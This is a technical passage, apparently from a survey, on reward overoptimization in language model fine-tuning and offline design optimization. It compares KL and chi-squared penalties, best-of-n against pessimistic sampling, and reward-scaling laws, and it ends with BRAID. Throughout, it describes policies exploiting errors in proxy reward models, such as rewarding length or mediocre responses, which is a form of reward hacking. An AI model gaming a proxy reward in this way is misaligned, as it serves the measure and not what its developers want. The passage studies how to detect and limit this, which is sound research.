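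Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. Most of the samples looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

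If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on the true reward. In their example, responses within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest predictions are for mediocre responses, so selecting very strongly for predicted reward brings the average true reward back to where it started. Gao and colleagues had similarly suggested that a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

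### A penalty on the probability ratio

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), so it grows slowly when a rare response becomes much more common. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes it too weak and recommend the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π₀) = ½ × average under π₀ of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²

Its advantage is a direct connection to the reward model's error. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on responses from the reference, and let C be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under π, which measures how well the reference covers π and equals 1 + 2χ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

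average error under π ≤ ε√C ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

for any β above zero. The predicted average minus βχ² is therefore a lower bound on the true average, apart from a fixed amount, and maximizing it is a form of pessimism. Repeating the lower-confidence-bound proof with β = ε/√C limits the loss against a comparison policy to 2ε√C, where C is now that policy's coverage. This is the counterpart of the earlier 2b(x). With ε = 0.05 and C = 4, the loss is at most 0.2.

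The best policy under this penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows in a straight line with its predicted reward instead of exponentially. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, the exploit gets a probability of 0.08 and the good response 0.79, so the average true reward is 0.63. A value of β does not mean the same thing under the two penalties, but the chi-squared penalty also wins if each uses its best β, by 0.71 to 0.27. The difference is therefore in the penalty's shape and not only its strength.

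The example favors the chi-squared penalty because the rare response is bad. If that response's true reward were 2, as predicted, the KL penalty at β = 0.25 would give an average reward of 1.71, and the chi-squared penalty would give 0.95.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues analyze a combination of KL and chi-squared penalties. Under this combination, no response becomes more than about 1 + R/β times as common as it was under the reference model, where R is the range of the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. A KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

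Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the risk with a safe response worth 0.5, which the reference produces half the time, and two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0. Each rare response has probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data, and all remaining responses are worth 0. About 13% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then rate the one worth 0 highest. Under a KL penalty with β = 1/(2 log n), that response becomes as likely as the safe one, however large n is. Doubling β fixes this example. With n = 10,000, the safe response then gets about 98% of the probability. The researchers use a more elaborate construction to show that a KL penalty can fail at every β.

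The chi-squared penalty still has to be tuned. Its best β depends on the reward model's error and on how well the reference covers good policies, and they say it is unclear how to choose β from data. An engineer choosing λ or κ for an offline design search has the same difficulty.

### Pessimism at sampling time

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both the chance of finding a good response and the exposure to errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, its loss is at most of the order of

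C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Even at the best n, the loss can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε. Ignoring constants and coverage, an error of 0.001 can then lead to a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n does nearly as well as the best method when no response is much more common under the comparison policy than under the reference.

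Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the chi-squared solution without retraining the language model:

1. Draw N responses from the reference and use their predicted rewards to estimate λ.
2. Accept each response with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂(y) − λ).
3. Return the first one accepted.

Here β controls how conservative the method is, and N determines only how closely the samples match the intended distribution, so increasing N doesn't weaken the guarantee. The method needs roughly R/β samples, whereas sampling from the KL solution in the same way can take exp(R/β).

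The experiments compared it with best-of-8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, relative to the unaided language model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Parameters | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | 0.87 ± 0.94 | −5.61 ± 1.13 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 4.10 ± 1.08 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.12 ± 0.95 |
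| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 12.44 ± 0.88 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |

The methods differed clearly only with the weakest reward model. On two other sets of questions, MMLU and MATH, every difference was within the uncertainty. The comparison used the best β for the new method but a fixed n for best-of-n, much as Design-Bench fixed the baseline at 200 steps. A smaller n would probably have avoided some of the 5.61% loss. Huang, Block and colleagues suggest that best-of-n is well suited to answers that are simply right or wrong, and that a finer measure of quality might show a larger difference between the methods.

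*Goodhart in the Planner* (November 2026) extends the KL and chi-squared rules from language models to robot planners that optimize rewards learned from human preferences. It derives a setting for how cautious the planner should be, which the planner can check from the weights of its own samples, and a threshold below which the planner should not search at all.

### How the frontier depends on the amount of data

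Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their model gives every possible response an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve the average reward by more than

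σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit involving K applies however good the reward model is. For best-of-128 it is 2.8σ, close to the actual average of the largest of 128 normal values, 2.6σ. The limit involving M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The largest of m normal values grows like √(2 log m), so raising K above log(1 + 2pM) can't help, and the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

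They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Replacing best-of-N with the exponential solution of the KL problem gave nearly the same fits.

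A linear function of log M fit almost as well as √log M for that proxy (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows a square root. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log M by only 40%.

The formula describes the best achievable gain, so it levels off as K grows and doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. In their proof, the reward model predicts each response's average reward given the data, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy, so optimizing against it causes no disappointment on average. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find each peak, so a developer without a gold model can't use the law to decide where to stop.

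Estimating the frontier of reward against KL takes many samples, even when the reward is known. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimated it for a safety task and a summarization task, using 10 to 10,000 responses per prompt. With 10 or 100 responses, the estimated curves were too low and ended too early at high KL. With 1,000 and 10,000, they were nearly identical over most of the range. Small samples miss the rare, high-reward responses that matter most when the penalty is weak. Similarly, a bold search in the tuning examples left few effective held-out designs.

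### How the two settings correspond

| Offline MBO | Reward optimization for language models |
|---|---|
| One design or a small batch | A distribution of responses to each prompt |
| A fixed dataset of designs | A reference model that can generate more samples |
| Measured scores | Comparisons between responses |
| A penalty in the surrogate, in the search, or in both | Usually a KL penalty on the search |
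| One final batch of tests | New feedback possible during training |

If a policy always returns the same design x, its KL divergence from the reference is −log π₀(x). The KL-penalized objective is then r̂(x) + β log π₀(x), which favors designs that are common in the reference. With a uniform reference over the 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight, the divergence is 11.1 whichever sequence the policy returns. The penalty then doesn't affect which sequence scores highest, although it would still spread out a policy that could return more than one.

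The chi-squared guarantee is also weak for single designs. One DNA sequence has C = 65,536 under that uniform reference, so an error of ε = 0.01 gives a loss bound of 2 × 0.01 × 256 = 5.12, which is uninformative because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. For a single continuous design with a smooth reference, both divergences are infinite. The guarantees therefore apply to methods that sample designs from a distribution, but not to plain gradient ascent.

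A reference language model can generate thousands of new responses, all at least plausible text, but a dataset of designs can't supply new designs unless someone trains a generative model on it. Best-of-n chooses only among samples from its reference, while gradient ascent can produce designs that no reference would generate. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in language reward models therefore give little reassurance about gradient ascent on a design surrogate.

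The formula for M comparisons doesn't apply directly to offline MBO either. It assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives information only about the responses it includes, whereas offline MBO relies on using measurements of one design to learn about others.

**Penalty in the surrogate against penalty on the search.** A KL penalty leaves the reward model unchanged, while conservative objective models (COMs) lower the surrogate's own predictions. In the simplified case where the surrogate can take any value at each design, COMs resemble the chi-squared penalty more than the KL penalty. Suppose ascent keeps moving designs towards higher predictions until every design it reaches has the same prediction, k. The earlier formula for COMs then gives

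μ(x)/D(x) = 1 + (y − k)/α

so the share of ascended designs rises in a straight line with the score, exactly as under a chi-squared penalty of strength α. In the two-region example at α = 0.5, 48% of the ascended designs end in region A and 52% in region B, and both predictions settle at 0.2. Real COMs use a smooth network and a fixed number of steps, so the match is only approximate.

**One batch versus repeated evaluation.** Developers of language models can collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add c × d × log k to the gold reward. With c = 0.5 and d = 3, four rounds would add about 2.1. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and c stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

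*Rent-Seeking Language Models* measures the gold reward of 10% of the training samples during RL with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005), and reports that frequent checks reduce the part of the proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support. Offline MBO allows neither new data nor such checks.

In both design optimization and reward optimization, the predicted score keeps rising after the true score has peaked, and a penalty can act mainly as a stopping rule. The fitted values of a and c don't carry over to design optimization, since they differed even between RL and best-of-n on the same reward model.

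### Using a conservative reward and a KL penalty together

Some design problems have both a fixed dataset of measurements and a generative model trained on a much larger set of unmeasured designs. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, combine the two kinds of caution for this case. Their method, BRAID, fine-tunes a diffusion model to maximize

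(average of r̂(x) − ĝ(x)) − β × KL(p‖p_pre)

where p is the distribution of designs it generates, p_pre is the original diffusion model's distribution and ĝ(x) is a confidence width like the earlier b(x). The solution is the earlier exponential formula with r̂ − ĝ in place of r̂. A diffusion model produces a design through many small denoising steps, and Uehara and colleagues prove that penalizing the KL divergence at every step gives this same final distribution.

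The two penalties protect against different failures. The KL penalty keeps designs valid, for example by making DNA resemble human DNA, but a valid design may still be far from any measured one. The width ĝ penalizes designs far from the measured ones, but it contains no information from the larger set about which designs are valid.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one natural way to include an uncertain reward, averaging exp(r/β) over its possible values, never lowers the effective reward. For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, it adds s²/(2β). With s = 0.5 and β = 0.25, an uncertain design would gain 0.5 points, whereas BRAID subtracts a penalty for the same uncertainty.

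If the intervals contain the true scores of all valid designs at once, BRAID's average true score falls short of that of any comparison distribution π by at most

β × KL(π‖p_pre) + 2√C × (root-mean-square width over the data)

where C is the largest ratio of a design's probability under π to its probability in the data. With β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 2, C = 25 and a typical width of 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. (The printed definition of C considers only designs that can occur in the data, but the bound needs C to be infinite when π includes others, as the paper's discussion says.) To cover designs better than any in the data, Uehara and colleagues replace C with a feature-based ratio like the one described earlier for linear models.

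The researchers tested BRAID on 200-letter DNA sequences that regulate genes, 50-letter RNA sequences, and images. For the two biological tasks, they withheld the highest-scoring sequences and evaluated the designs with a neural network trained on separate data. BRAID scored higher than the same fine-tuning without ĝ, and both scored higher than diffusion models that generate designs to match a high target score. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact numbers.

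On the image task, an automatic aesthetic scorer gave high scores to nearly identical pictures whatever the prompt. Uehara and colleagues therefore assigned zero to any picture in which a second model did not detect the requested object. Without ĝ, the predicted reward rose quickly, but many pictures no longer matched their prompts.

Both versions used the same β, so the comparison isolates the benefit of the conservative reward. It doesn't show whether a larger β alone would have worked as well, and the main experiments didn't test BRAID without the KL penalty. Uehara and colleagues also used a limited number of queries to the true score to choose the penalty strengths and the length of training. An engineer working fully offline could not make those queries.
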